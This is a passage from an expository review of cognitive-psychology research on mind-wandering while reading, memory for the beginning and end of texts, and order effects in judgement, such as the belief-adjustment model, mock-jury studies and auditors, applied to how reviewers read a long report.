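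The whole session came to about 4,100 words, or 14 pages of the imagined report, so the experiment can't show what happens after that. Reading eight unrelated passages is also different from following one long argument. A connected document may hold attention better because the reader wants to know how it comes out, but an early lapse also has more chance to cause problems later. In Jonathan Smallwood's cascade model, an inattentive reader takes in the words poorly and so doesn't form a clear picture of what the text means. D'Mello and Mills add that a poor picture makes further lapses more likely. In the forty-page report, someone who drifted off during a definition on page 12 might not be able to follow page 38, which relies on it. Unlike these students, a reviewer can turn back to page 12, but only after realising that something is missing.

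The students also had little at stake, since they took part for course credit. Professional reviewers may have stronger reasons to concentrate, although the evidence that this helps is mixed. Extra motivation reduced both kinds of mind-wandering in a monotonous attention task that Forrin and colleagues cite. But when Mills, D'Mello and Kopp raised or lowered the value of understanding a text, readers' minds wandered about as much as before. Rereading is not a dependable remedy either, because people's minds wander more the second time.

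### How strongly lapses go with poor comprehension

*The relationship between mind wandering and reading comprehension* (Bonifacci, Viroli and colleagues, 2023) pooled 73 correlations from 25 papers with 3,926 participants. People whose minds wandered more tended to understand less. The average correlation was −0.21 overall and −0.23 in studies that used thought probes. Correcting for results that may have gone unpublished moved the overall figure to −0.25.

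These correlations are modest. A correlation of −0.21 means that mind-wandering is associated with about 4% of the variation in comprehension scores (0.21 squared is about 0.04). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 57% of readers whose minds wander more than average would have below-average comprehension, compared with 43% of other readers.

D'Mello and Mills found a stronger correlation of −0.31 by combining results from an earlier meta-analysis with results from their own laboratory. The weaker correlation from Bonifacci and colleagues is probably the better estimate because it came from a systematic literature search, which D'Mello and Mills acknowledge they did not do.

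A correlation of this kind compares people's overall rates of mind-wandering with their overall scores, so it can look weak even if lapses seriously harm comprehension while they last. A few probes give only a rough estimate of how often someone's mind wandered, and a reader can daydream through one paragraph and then face questions about another. The effect of a lapse on the passage being read at that moment matters more to a reviewer. Smallwood and his collaborators came closer to testing this with a detective story. Readers whose minds were wandering when the story mentioned the villain's hood were less likely to work out later that the man in the hood was the villain.

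In Forrin and colleagues' data, comprehension of a passage was about 15 percentage points lower among students whose minds were wandering at both probes than among those whose minds were wandering at neither. Comprehension also fell by nine points between the first passage and the eighth, which was the last. If the lapses caused the 15-point difference, the increase in mind-wandering by the eighth passage would account for about five of those nine points.

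The same calculation shows why it is hard to prove that section length affects comprehension. Longer sections raised mind-wandering by six points, which would lower scores by only about one point. Students scored 50.8% on passages with long sections and 53.3% on passages with short ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forrin and his collaborators had usually found a small but significant difference in their earlier experiments.

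Bonifacci and colleagues found no sign that the link between mind-wandering and comprehension changed with the length of the text. The texts averaged about 3,000 words, but only about half of the results came with a word count. The link could still be different for very long documents.

### Whether dull or difficult text causes both

Mind-wandering and poor comprehension might go together because the same texts cause both. Readers' minds wander when a text is hard or dull, and readers would do worse on questions about such a text even if they paid attention throughout.

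Bonifacci and colleagues tested whether the correlation depended on difficulty or interest and found no significant effect of either. But only four of the 73 results included any measure of difficulty, so this does little to settle whether difficulty produces the correlation. Even with more data, the test would show only whether the correlation is stronger for some texts than for others.

When everyone in a study reads the same text, differences between texts can't explain why some readers do worse, though the text may still be harder or duller for some of them. Readers with a smaller working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, tend to have more lapses of attention and lower comprehension. McVay and Kane (2012) found that mind-wandering accounted for part, but not all, of the link between working memory and comprehension.

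The best evidence comes from experiments that change how much people's minds wander but keep the text the same, so the text's difficulty can't explain the results. D'Mello and Mills describe one by Kopp and colleagues, who got some people to think about their own concerns, such as short-term plans, before reading. Those people's minds wandered more, and the extra mind-wandering statistically explained an effect on comprehension.

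In another experiment, Faber and colleagues set the same text in either black Arial or grey Comic Sans, which is harder to read. Readers' minds wandered less with the harder typeface, and this difference again accounted for an effect on comprehension. This result isn't enough to justify printing reports in a harder typeface. By contrast, Steindorf, Pink and colleagues (2023), in *When there is noise on Sherlock Holmes*, gave 175 people a detective novella to read or listen to and found that minds wandered more when the words were harder to make out.

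Neither Kopp's nor Faber's experiment is conclusive, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a preparation or typeface, but not to mind wandering. People preoccupied with their plans may have read less carefully even while their attention was on the text. D'Mello and Mills therefore call the support for a causal link tentative. Dull or difficult text probably explains some of the correlation, but it can't easily explain why people understood the same pages less well after someone reminded them of their plans.

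## Which parts of a text are remembered

Even someone who reads every word of a long document attentively will forget much of it. To find out which parts people remember, psychologists began with lists of unrelated words, because no word on such a list is more important than another. These experiments produced the standard explanations of primacy and recency, the tendencies to remember the first and last items better than those in the middle. This pattern appears less reliably in connected prose, where recall also depends on how important an idea is.

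### Word lists

In 1962 Murdock gave 103 psychology students lists of 10 to 40 words, with a new word every second or every two seconds, and tested their free recall after each list. According to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, the students recalled words at the beginning and end of a list best. The advantage for early words levelled off after the first three or four, and the one for late words covered about the last eight, even in a list of 40. Recall was roughly flat in between. By these figures, the flat middle would contain about three words in a list of 15 and 28 in a list of 40, so a longer list mostly adds words that people remember poorly.

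Glanzer and Cunitz showed in 1966 that different factors affect recall of the beginning and end of a list. Army enlisted men learned lists of 20 common one-syllable nouns. When each word stayed in view for two or three seconds instead of one, the men recalled more words from the beginning and middle of the list, but hardly any more from the end. In another experiment, with 15-word lists, the men either recalled the words immediately or first counted aloud for 10 or 30 seconds. Counting lowered recall of the last words, and after 30 seconds their advantage had disappeared. Recall of the early and middle words hardly changed. *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory* later reported a similar pattern, in which a delay affected only recall of the end of the list, while list length and the meaningfulness of the items affected recall of the beginning.

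### The two-store account

Glanzer and Cunitz explained their results with two memory stores. Short-term memory holds a few items for seconds, and long-term memory holds far more for much longer. People move words into long-term memory partly by repeating them silently, or rehearsing them. They can give the first word on a list all of their rehearsal, but they have to divide it between the first two words once the second appears, and by the tenth word there is little left for each. The last words are still in short-term memory when the test begins, so people can report them from there unless counting has pushed them out. Words in the middle get little rehearsal and are no longer in short-term memory by then.

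Stanford researchers tested the account's claim about rehearsal by recording people as they rehearsed aloud. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, they report that people rehearsed the early words most and were more likely to recall a word the more they had rehearsed it. Studies of brain damage also fit the account. Baddeley and Hitch (1993), in *The recency effect*, cite work showing that recency was normal in amnesic patients with poor long-term memory but disrupted in patients with damaged short-term memory.

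The account also predicts that people will have trouble recalling the last words later on. If short-term memory holds four or five words, a word from the middle of a list stays there until about four more have arrived, and people can rehearse it in the meantime. They rehearse the last words less because the test starts almost at once. Craik (1970), in *The fate of primary memory items in free recall*, retested people on lists they had already recalled, and this time they recalled the words from the ends of the lists worst. If prose works the same way, the final pages of a report may seem fresh when the reviewer closes it but be hard to recall the next day.

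### Recency after distraction

The main objection to the two-store account came from an experiment on how tests affect learning. Bjork (2001) recalls in *Recency and Recovery in Human Memory* that he and William Whitten tried to eliminate primacy and recency effects from the experiment. They showed people pairs of words, told them to rehearse only the current pair, and had them do arithmetic before and after each one. After the last pair, the arithmetic continued for much longer than short-term memory was thought to last. The two-store account predicted a flat recall curve, but people still remembered the first and last pairs better than those in the middle.

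Bjork and Whitten proposed in 1974 that recency comes from the way people search their memories. People search backward from the present, and they find an event more easily when it stands apart in time from its neighbours. Two events seem closer together the longer ago they happened. Robert Crowder compared this to looking back at telephone poles from a moving train, where the nearest poles are easy to tell apart and the distant ones run together.

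This idea is called the ratio rule because it compares the time between successive items with the delay before recall. In Glanzer and Cunitz's experiment, the words came three seconds apart, so after 30 seconds of counting the ratio was 3/30, or 0.1, and the recency effect had disappeared. In a later version of Bjork and Whitten's procedure, the words came 16.5 seconds apart and recall began about 15 seconds after the last one. That ratio is about 1.1, and the recency effect remained in most of the experiments that used it.

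Glenberg and his colleagues varied both intervals and found that a simple formula fit the results:

size of the recency effect = a + b × log(time between items ÷ delay before recall)

The researchers estimate the constants a and b from the data. The formula predicts the same recency for words 4 seconds apart after a 12-second delay as for words 12 seconds apart after a 36-second delay, since both ratios are one to three. It held for intervals of a few seconds and for items up to a week apart that people recalled up to two weeks later.

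The recency advantage fades over time. When Bjork and Whitten tested people on four lists at the end of a session, the last pairs in each list no longer had an advantage, but people recalled more from the later lists than from the earlier ones. By the next day, that difference had disappeared too.

Recency effects also occur outside the laboratory, over much longer periods. Rugby players asked to name the teams they had played that season remembered the recent ones best. Visitors to a research unit in Cambridge who had parked there once could remember where they had parked about as well after a month as on the same day, but those who had parked there twice did considerably worse. Both groups had waited a month, so the difference came from having a similar memory, which made the right one harder to pick out.

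Poltrock and MacLeod (1977), in *Primacy and Recency in the Continuous Distractor Paradigm*, defended the two-store account. They argued that people keep rehearsing during distraction even when told not to, and that short-term memory loses its contents more slowly when it holds only a few items. Their first experiment, which tested 60 students on only half of the lists, found no recency. Recency appeared in an experiment with 22 students tested after every list, and it grew from one list to the next. In a third experiment, students also learned to write down the last words of each list earlier in their answers. Poltrock and MacLeod concluded that recency comes from a learned habit of emptying short-term memory first.

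Their argument could explain recency after 15 seconds of counting backwards, but not over a rugby season. The two-store account would need a second mechanism for long intervals, even though the same formula fits both short and long ones. Watkins and Peynircioğlu found another problem in 1983. They mixed items from three very different categories, such as sounds to identify and objects to draw, into lists of 45 items. Recency covered about the last seven items in each category. Those items spanned the last 21 places in the list, too many for a store that holds only a few. How people retrieve memories therefore explains recency better than a store that holds the last few items.

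Primacy is less disputed. Bjork agrees that it depends on extra rehearsal, and the effect shrinks when people have less opportunity or reason to rehearse. Glenberg, in *A two-process account of long-term serial position effects*, reduced primacy by making the task between word pairs harder, and by not telling people they would have to remember the words. Neither change affected recency. Poltrock and MacLeod found primacy when students had studied for a recall test, but not when they expected only to recognise the words. A reviewer who is looking for mistakes isn't trying to memorise the opening pages, so the advantage of those pages may be smaller than laboratory curves suggest.

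### Holding digits in mind

People remember less of a list when they do a second task at the same time, but they keep most of the recency effect, the tendency to recall the last items better. In *Working Memory*, Baddeley and Hitch (1974) had people remember digits while listening to lists of 16 unrelated words, one every two seconds. If the recency effect and memory for digits used the same small store, holding six digits would leave almost no room for the last words.

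In one experiment, 42 undergraduates heard zero, three or six digits before each word list and had to remember them until they had recalled the words. Half recalled the words immediately, and half first spent 30 seconds copying down letters. In another experiment, 34 undergraduates saw sets of digits on a screen during the list and wrote each set down from memory after it vanished. For comparison, they sometimes copied the digits while they were still visible.

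| Percentage of words recalled | No digits to remember | Three digits | Six digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits before the list, immediate recall | 43.9 | 41.6 | 35.2 |
| Digits before the list, delayed recall | 35.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Digits throughout the list, both kinds of recall | 31.8 | 31.2 | 24.8 |

People recalled between one and two fewer words per list when they had to remember six digits at the same time. Three digits made little difference, and the effect was not statistically significant when the digits appeared throughout the list. Hitch (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, likewise describes little or no interference from loads well below the number of digits a person can hold.

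When the digits came before the list, they mainly reduced recall of the earlier words. But almost all the students said they had rehearsed the digits, most of them mainly at the start of the list. By the last words, they might have learned the digits well enough to stop thinking about them. Baddeley and Hitch ran the other experiment to rule this out, and the last words still had their usual advantage.

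A test of whether the digits hurt recall more at some positions than at others found no significant difference. The experiment therefore shows that recall still rose for the last words under load, but it doesn't prove that those words escaped the loss altogether. Baddeley and Hitch's 1993 review gives stronger support for that claim. It describes two further experiments in which remembering digits lowered recall of earlier words but didn't affect recency.

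Baddeley and Hitch replaced the idea of a passive short-term store with working memory, a limited workspace. In their model, a small store for speech-like material can hold about three digits with little effect on the workspace. Six digits exceed the store's capacity and take up part of the workspace needed to transfer words into long-term memory. The digit task ended before recall began, so it impaired memory while people were taking in the words. Similarly, a reviewer who answers messages while reading page 12 may not be able to recover what they missed by concentrating later.

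Baddeley and Hitch found similar losses with short spoken passages. In one experiment, 30 people heard six passages of about 170 words and then tried to fill in every fifth word from memory. With six digits to remember during each sentence, they filled in 13.3 of about 33 blanks in descriptions, compared with 16.8 without that load. The scores were 18.0 and 20.1 for stories, and 13.6 and 14.5 for arguments, where the difference was not significant. This test mostly measured memory for exact wording, so Baddeley and Hitch also asked 15 undergraduates questions about the gist of shorter passages. Scores out of 8 fell from 5.9 with no load to 5.6 with three digits and 4.8 with six. They did not report which parts of the passages people forgot, so these results don't show whether load changes the serial position curve for prose.

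### From lists to prose

Researchers have not consistently found the U-shaped curve in connected text. Deese and Kaufman compared unorganised word lists with organised material in 1957, and Freebody and Anderson count them among those who found clear primacy and recency in prose. Others, including Meyer and McConkie in 1973, found primacy without recency. In 1960, Richardson and Voss found no relation between position and recall.

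The disagreement may arise partly because the sentences of a text, unlike the words on a list, depend on each other. If Meyer and McConkie were right, an idea's level in the text's structure affects recall more than its position does. In the 1970s, Walter Kintsch and his colleagues, among others, found that people remember central ideas better than peripheral ones.

Structure helps people remember even single words. In *Hierarchical Retrieval Schemes in Recall of Categorized Word Lists*, Bower, Clark and colleagues (1969) found that people recalled two to three times as many words from lists arranged in categories and subcategories as from lists arranged at random. The benefit was smaller on recognition tests, which suggests that structure helps people retrieve words as well as store them.

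Yeari, van den Broek and Oudega (2015), in *Processing and memory of central versus peripheral information*, tested whether people remember central ideas better than peripheral ones regardless of why they are reading. They gave 64 students at Leiden University ten texts of 314 to 471 words. Three judges rated how much each piece of information mattered for understanding the text. Some students read for entertainment, some to prepare a presentation, and others to study for a test with open or multiple-choice questions. All of them then took a multiple-choice test with one central and one peripheral question per text.

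Students remembered more central than peripheral information, whatever their purpose for reading. They also spent longer on central information the first time they read it, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage, because longer reading times predicted better memory only for peripheral information. One possible reason is that readers connect a central idea to many others in the text, which gives them more ways to retrieve it, while their memory for a detail depends more on how long they spend reading it. However, the test had only ten questions of each kind, and the questions about details may have been harder.

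### Position and importance compared

In 1981, Freebody and Anderson reported a direct comparison of position and importance. They had 228 sixth-grade pupils in Illinois read two or three passages each, of about 250 to 300 words. Four of the eight passages came from a social studies course, and the researchers wrote the other four in a similar style. Another 110 pupils, about 20 for each passage, rated importance on a three-point scale. Before recalling a passage, readers answered an unrelated vocabulary question so that they couldn't just repeat the last words they had seen.

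Early ideas had a clear advantage, and late ideas had a smaller one. Freebody and Anderson calculated how much of the variation in recall between ideas went with each factor:

| Factor | Share of the variation in recall |
|---|---|
| Position: overall decline from beginning to end | 4.57% |
| Position: bend in the curve, with a rise near the end | 1.74% |
| Rated importance | 3.70% |
| Other combinations of the two | 0.41% |
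| Unexplained | 89.58% |

Position predicted recall somewhat better than importance did, explaining 6.3% of the variation against 3.7%. Their simple correlations with recall were nearly equal in size (−0.21 for position and 0.19 for importance), so most of that lead came from the rise in recall near the end of the text. Position is also known exactly, while importance was measured by averaging about 20 children's opinions. That average contains some error, which would make importance look like a weaker predictor than it is. Freebody and Anderson published the study as a journal article in 1986.

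Neither factor predicts much about any particular idea. Recall declined significantly from beginning to end in five of the eight passages and rose significantly near the end in only two. One of those two ended by comparing a tariff to a fence between countries. Almost 24% of pupils recalled this comparison, which Freebody and Anderson call unusually many. The other ended by describing a game whose players often wore only chaps and shirts, a detail that 29.5% recalled although it hardly mattered to the passage. Both endings were vivid, and pupils might have remembered them just as well if they had come in the middle.

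The passages were also no longer than one page of the forty-page report. Freebody and Anderson measured an advantage for the top of a page over its middle, which may not extend to page 2 over page 20. Mind-wandering also rises over a session, which could lower recall of a long document's later pages.

### Reviewing with the text open

These experiments tested memory after the text was taken away, whereas a reviewer can usually look back at it. Memory hardly matters for catching a mistake that is visible in a single sentence, such as percentages that add up to 110. A reviewer may catch the error even if they forget the sentence a minute later.

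To notice a contradiction between distant sections, a reviewer has to remember some of the earlier section while reading the later one. Suppose page 5 says that a survey covered 1,200 households, and page 35 reports results for 1,500. Each page looks fine by itself, so a reviewer who remembers nothing of page 5 has no reason to turn back, even though checking would take only seconds.

Page 35 provides a reminder because it mentions the same survey. This makes the reviewer's task easier than free recall, but harder than a recognition test, because the sentence from page 5 isn't there to recognise. Recency would be little help, because at one page a minute the reviewer read page 5 half an hour ago, and by the ratio rule it would no longer stand out from pages 4 and 6.

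Whether the reviewer notices the contradiction would then depend mainly on how well they took in page 5. Two conflicting statements of the main finding should be easier to catch than two conflicting sample sizes, because people remember central ideas better than details. A reviewer who was doing a second task while reading page 5, such as answering a message, might also miss the conflict on page 35, even if they read that page with full attention. These are inferences from recall experiments, in which nobody had to find a contradiction.

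## How the order of evidence changes the weight it gets

Suppose a forty-page report on a new clinic has one section on patients who recovered faster and another on costs that ran over budget. Two reviewers could read both sections attentively and remember them equally well, but rate the clinic differently because they read the sections in opposite orders. Experiments with lists of adjectives, court cases and company letters have found such differences, though sometimes the first evidence counts more and sometimes the last.

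### Impressions from a list of traits

The social psychologist Solomon Asch (1946) read people short lists of traits and asked them to describe the person each list referred to. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse. People who heard the good traits first mostly imagined an able person with a few faults. Those who heard "envious" first tended to imagine someone whose faults got in the way of their abilities.

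Asch thought the first words created a general impression that changed how people understood the later ones. "Critical" might suggest good judgement in someone intelligent and industrious, but spite in someone envious and stubborn. He did not regard this as an error, because he thought people have to relate traits to one another to see the whole person clearly.

Later researchers considered two other explanations for primacy. One is attention decrement, in which people pay less attention to later words. The other is discounting, in which people hear a late word but give it little weight because it contradicts the impression they have formed. Discounting is close to Asch's account, since both assume that people compare late words with early ones.

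The remedy for a review depends on which of the two explanations applies. Getting the reviewer to read page 38 carefully should restore its weight if their attention has dropped by that point, but it could leave the verdict unchanged if they discount whatever doesn't fit.

### Attention decrement against discounting

In *Number averaging behavior*, Hendrick and Costantini (1970) discuss their own test of the two explanations with trait words. If discounting causes primacy, the effect should grow when the good and bad traits clash more strongly, but it did not. If falling attention causes primacy, the effect should disappear when people have to attend to every word. It did disappear when people had to pronounce each word, and the last words then counted more than the first. An earlier experiment that required people to remember the words had also failed to find primacy.

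These results favour attention decrement, but they don't settle the matter. Besides holding attention, pronouncing each word might prompt people to revise their opinion at every word instead of forming one at the end, and that alone could produce recency.

Hendrick and Costantini then repeated the test with numbers, which don't change one another's meaning as traits might. Seventeen students heard sets of six numbers, one every two seconds, and guessed the average of each set. Each set had three numbers between 100 and 200 and three between 5 and 50. One set was 183, 169, 175, 20, 18 and 10. Its true average was 96, but the average guess was 101 when the high numbers came first and 81 when the low numbers came first.

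Across all six sets, guesses were 16.6 points higher when the high numbers came first. If the students' guesses were weighted averages, the first three numbers got about 56% of the weight and the last three about 44%. The imbalance is modest, but it shows that primacy can occur without any change of meaning.

In a second experiment, the effect was larger for sets with a bigger gap between high and low numbers (14.0 points against 8.2). This result could fit either discounting or attention decrement. People may have discounted the late numbers more because they clashed more with the early ones, but a fixed 56–44 split would also produce a bigger difference when the numbers are further apart.

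The effect reversed when people had to respond more often, and later evidence counted more. In 1964 Norman Anderson had people guess the average after every number, and the most recent numbers counted most. In *Sequential effects in impression formation with binary intermittent responding* (1969), 100 undergraduates said after each of six adjectives whether they liked the person described, and later adjectives also influenced their answers more. The researchers used all 20 possible orders of three favourable and three unfavourable adjectives, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual sequence.

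### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the belief-adjustment model in 1992 to predict when each effect would occur. In the model, a person has an opinion between 0 and 1, such as how likely it is that the clinic works, and changes it as evidence comes in:

new opinion = old opinion + weight × (evidence − reference point)

When people judge whether evidence speaks for or against a claim, the reference point is 0, and evidence runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The weight depends on the old opinion and on the kind of evidence:

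weight on negative evidence = α × old opinion

weight on positive evidence = β × (1 − old opinion)

The constants α and β are the person's sensitivities to negative and positive evidence. The more strongly someone believes something, the more negative evidence lowers the belief and the less positive evidence raises it. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes the current opinion as an anchor from which people adjust, and the same bad news has more impact when the anchor is higher.

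Suppose a reviewer starts at 0.5, both sensitivities are 1, and the report contains good news worth +0.5 and bad news worth −0.5.

| | Good news first | Bad news first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the first item | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| After the second item | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

The same evidence leaves the reviewer doubtful if the bad news comes second and favourable if it comes first. Bad news lowers the reviewer's opinion by 0.25 when it comes first and by 0.375 when it comes second, because the good news has already raised that opinion and it has further to fall. Good news likewise adds more when the opinion is already low.

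The two final opinions differ by 0.25, the product of the strengths of the good and bad news (0.5 × 0.5). With sensitivities of 1, the difference equals that product for any starting opinion. Two weak items worth +0.2 and −0.2 would produce a difference of only 0.04. If both items are positive, say +0.5 and +0.2, the reviewer ends at 0.8 in either order.

Treating the reviewer's opinion as a running average also explains the recency in this example. Good news worth +0.5 moves the opinion halfway to 1, and bad news worth −0.5 moves it halfway to 0. The last item therefore makes up half of the final opinion, while the first item and the starting opinion make up a quarter each. To weight all three equally, the reviewer would have to move halfway for the first item but only a third of the way for the second. Recency occurs here because the reviewer gives each new item half the weight, however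 much evidence came before it.

Hogarth and Einhorn assumed that people become less sensitive to new items as a series gets longer, since each one is a smaller part of everything they have seen. Their model represents attention decrement as this drop in sensitivity. If the reviewer's sensitivity drops from 1 to two-thirds by the second item, the final opinion is 0.5 in both orders. If it drops to one-half, the final opinion is about 0.56 when the good news comes first and 0.44 when the bad news comes first, which is a primacy effect.

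### What the model predicts

The model's predictions also depend on whether people revise their opinion after each item (step-by-step judgement) or give one opinion after all the evidence (end-of-sequence judgement). For end-of-sequence judgement, the model predicts primacy if the series is short and simple, because people adjust too little from the first item. It predicts recency if the material is complex, because people find it too hard to hold everything in mind until the end, so they update as they go along even though nobody has asked them to.

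Baird and Zelin (2000) summarise the predictions in *The Effects of Information Ordering on Investor Perceptions*. They call a series long if it has more than 12 items, and a task complex if it involves a lot of information or unfamiliar material.

| Evidence | Simple task, one opinion at the end | Simple task, opinion after each item | Complex task, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad, short series | Primacy | Recency | Recency |
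| Good and bad, long series | Primacy | Primacy | Primacy |
| All good or all bad, short series | Primacy | No effect | No effect |
| All good or all bad, long series | Primacy | Primacy | Primacy |

The entries for long series are best understood as a pull towards primacy that strengthens as sensitivity falls. The equation does not predict a sudden change in behaviour at the thirteenth item.

These categories are hard to apply to a real report. Forty pages contain more than 12 statements, so the model predicts primacy. But a reviewer might think of the report as eight findings, which would make the series short and complex, and then the model predicts recency. Unless researchers decide in advance what counts as an item and what counts as complex, they can make almost any result fit the model.

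### A president's letter and company news

Baird and Zelin tested one of the predictions by giving 92 part-time MBA students a letter from the president of an imaginary company. The letter had one paragraph of six positive sentences and one of six negative sentences, and half of the students got the positive paragraph first. After reading the whole letter, all the students rated the company on 38 statements, using a scale from 1 to 7.

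The students who read the good news first gave the company higher ratings for its past performance (4.04 against 3.77) and its future prospects (3.59 against 3.35). The model predicts this primacy effect when people read a short, simple text and give a single opinion at the end. Both differences were small, about a quarter of a point. Baird and Zelin had predicted the direction and used one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would have given p-values of about 0.08 for past performance and 0.02 for future prospects, so only the second would have met the usual 0.05 threshold.

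Other experiments have supported the prediction of recency. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, found that people gave more weight to the later of two conflicting pieces of evidence, and that the effect was larger when the two pieces differed more in value. Training people to understand the task and assess the evidence did not eliminate the effect.

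But one finding by Tubbs and colleagues contradicts the model, which predicts no order effect when people judge two pieces of good news step by step. When the researchers compared the same people's judgements of different pairs of evidence, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how much the two pieces differed in value. It did not matter whether both pointed the same way.

A plain running average can explain this result, because each item moves the opinion towards its own value. Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and moves halfway towards each item. Strong good news worth 0.9 raises the opinion to 0.7, and mild good news worth 0.6 then lowers it to 0.65. The opposite order gives 0.725. Similarly, a report could leave a worse impression by ending its list of successes with a minor one. One version of Hogarth and Einhorn's equation works this way, with the old opinion as the reference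 point, but they intended it for estimates of quantities.

The model predicts primacy for long series of evidence, but Pinsker (2011) found recency in every condition of all three experiments. Participants received long series of good and bad news about companies, either one item at a time or all together. In the experiments with 40 items, the recency effect was stronger when people received the items one at a time. Pinsker suggests that investors may look for information actively, which would keep their attention from falling.

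### Evidence in court

The order of evidence has practical consequences in criminal trials. In the United Kingdom, the defence may speak last before the verdict, but in US federal courts, the prosecution gets a final reply. Findings from studies of legal judgements conflict on which position is more persuasive. In some studies, people were more likely to convict when the incriminating testimony came first, while in others, the same evidence led to more guilty verdicts when it came from the last witness than from the first.

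In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado tested whether this disagreement comes from when people give their judgements. They wrote a criminal case with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. In their first study, 159 people read one side's evidence and then the other's. About half judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and the others only after each set of four.

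People who judged every piece of evidence gave an average probability of guilt of 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. Their verdicts shifted in the same direction. Among people who judged complete sets, order made no significant difference to the probability or the verdict.

These results support the model's prediction for step-by-step judgement but not its claim that complex cases produce recency no matter when people give their opinion. Qiao and Lagnado acknowledge that their case may not have been demanding enough to force people to update as they read. Mita and Almilia (2019), in *Examining belief-adjustment model and investors overconfidence on investment decision making*, found the same pattern among Indonesian students acting as investors, who showed recency when they judged step by step but no order effect when they judged at the end.

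Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model may better describe how people judge a complete set of evidence. In this model, jurors fit the evidence into a causal account of what happened, so the order of the two sides matters little if the evidence forms a coherent story. The order within each side's evidence can still matter. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors' decisions changed when the evidence followed the order of events instead of a list of legal issues. By analogy, scattering the stages of an argument over several chapters of a report could weaken the argument even for someone who reads every page.

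In Qiao and Lagnado's second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. They put the probability of guilt at 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did, but the difference was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency depends on people evaluating the last evidence piece by piece. This conclusion is tentative, because the difference was still in the direction of recency and 93 people are too few to rule out a gap of several percentage points.

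The participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if not. Qiao and Lagnado applied Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, to these estimates to calculate what each person should have concluded. The step-by-step judgements did not differ significantly from these predictions at any single stage. That is surprising in a group that showed recency, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of guilt by one factor for each piece of evidence, and the product is the same in any order. Either people judged the same piece to be stronger or weaker depending on what they had already read, or small departures from the rule added up over the eight stages.

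When the defence came last, people who judged complete sets put the probability of guilt at 50%, although their own estimates of the evidence implied 63%. A judgement made at the end can therefore show no measurable order effect and still not reflect how strong the person thinks the evidence is.

Stating an opinion early doesn't necessarily make people stick to it. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) describes a study in which researchers asked some mock jurors midway through a trial which side they favoured. The researchers expected this to increase the influence of early evidence, but it did not.

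### Auditors and other professionals

Auditors judge whether a company's accounts are reliable from evidence that arrives in pieces, so they are a natural group for testing the model. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews accounting research built on the model. In an experiment reported in *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments* (Morton, 1993), 85 experienced auditors and 50 auditing students read about strengths and weaknesses in a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or detect serious errors in its accounts. Half read about the strengths first, and half read about the weaknesses first.

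Morton expected people who felt confident in their opinion to resist later evidence and show primacy, and less confident people to overreact to it and show recency. The students' judgements fit this theory, but the auditors' did not. Whenever a group of experienced auditors showed an order effect, the later evidence counted more.

Experience can even make someone more sensitive to order. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts studied how tax professionals revised their opinions about ambiguous tax treatments. The order of the information influenced the experienced professionals but what the client wanted did not, while the inexperienced professionals showed the reverse pattern. Experience seems to have protected the professionals from pressure to please the client.

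Practice with feedback doesn't reliably prevent order effects. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people learned to classify aircraft as hostile or commercial from two clues, the route and the identification signal. They found out after each trial whether they were right, but the order of the clues still affected their beliefs. *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* reports that order effects remained in another tactical task even after people had correctly learned most of the frequencies that show how much each clue should count.

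### Time pressure and fatigue

The experiments described so far gave people roughly enough time to consider the evidence. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) proposed that people in a hurry stop considering alternatives once they have a plausible answer, which they called "epistemic freezing". Early evidence would then shape the answer, and later evidence would be unlikely to change it. Kruglanski and Freund predicted that time pressure would increase primacy and that fear of being judged wrong would reduce it. They tested this in three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers.

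A follow-up paper from 1985, *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, reports that three further experiments confirmed the predictions and agreed with the 1983 findings. In one of them, the researchers varied the time pressure and how much a mistaken judgement would harm the person being judged. Primacy was stronger under time pressure and weaker when a mistake would do more harm.

Kruglanski later attributed these results to a need for closure, the desire for a definite answer. According to *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), this need makes people reach an answer quickly ("seizing") and then hold on to it ("freezing"). Time pressure increases the need because an open question takes time to resolve.

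Fatigue appears to have a similar effect. Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, asked people for their impressions of someone after a long university exam. They gave more weight to early information than people who were not tired. The difference disappeared when the researchers told participants they would be accountable for their judgements, so tired people could evidently give later information more weight when they had a reason to. An exam also leaves people stressed and eager to go home, so fatigue may not have been the only cause.

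This work used short descriptions of people, which participants could take in completely even under pressure. With a long report, a deadline could give the early pages more weight, because the reviewer may form an opinion from them and stop questioning it, and may also never reach the later pages.

Hogarth and Einhorn predict that complexity has the opposite effect. When there is too much to combine at the end, people update as they read, and recent evidence gains weight. Deadlines and fatigue favour early evidence instead. A tired reviewer with twenty minutes to read a difficult report would be subject to both effects, and these studies don't show which would be stronger.

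### Motivation and labelled blocks

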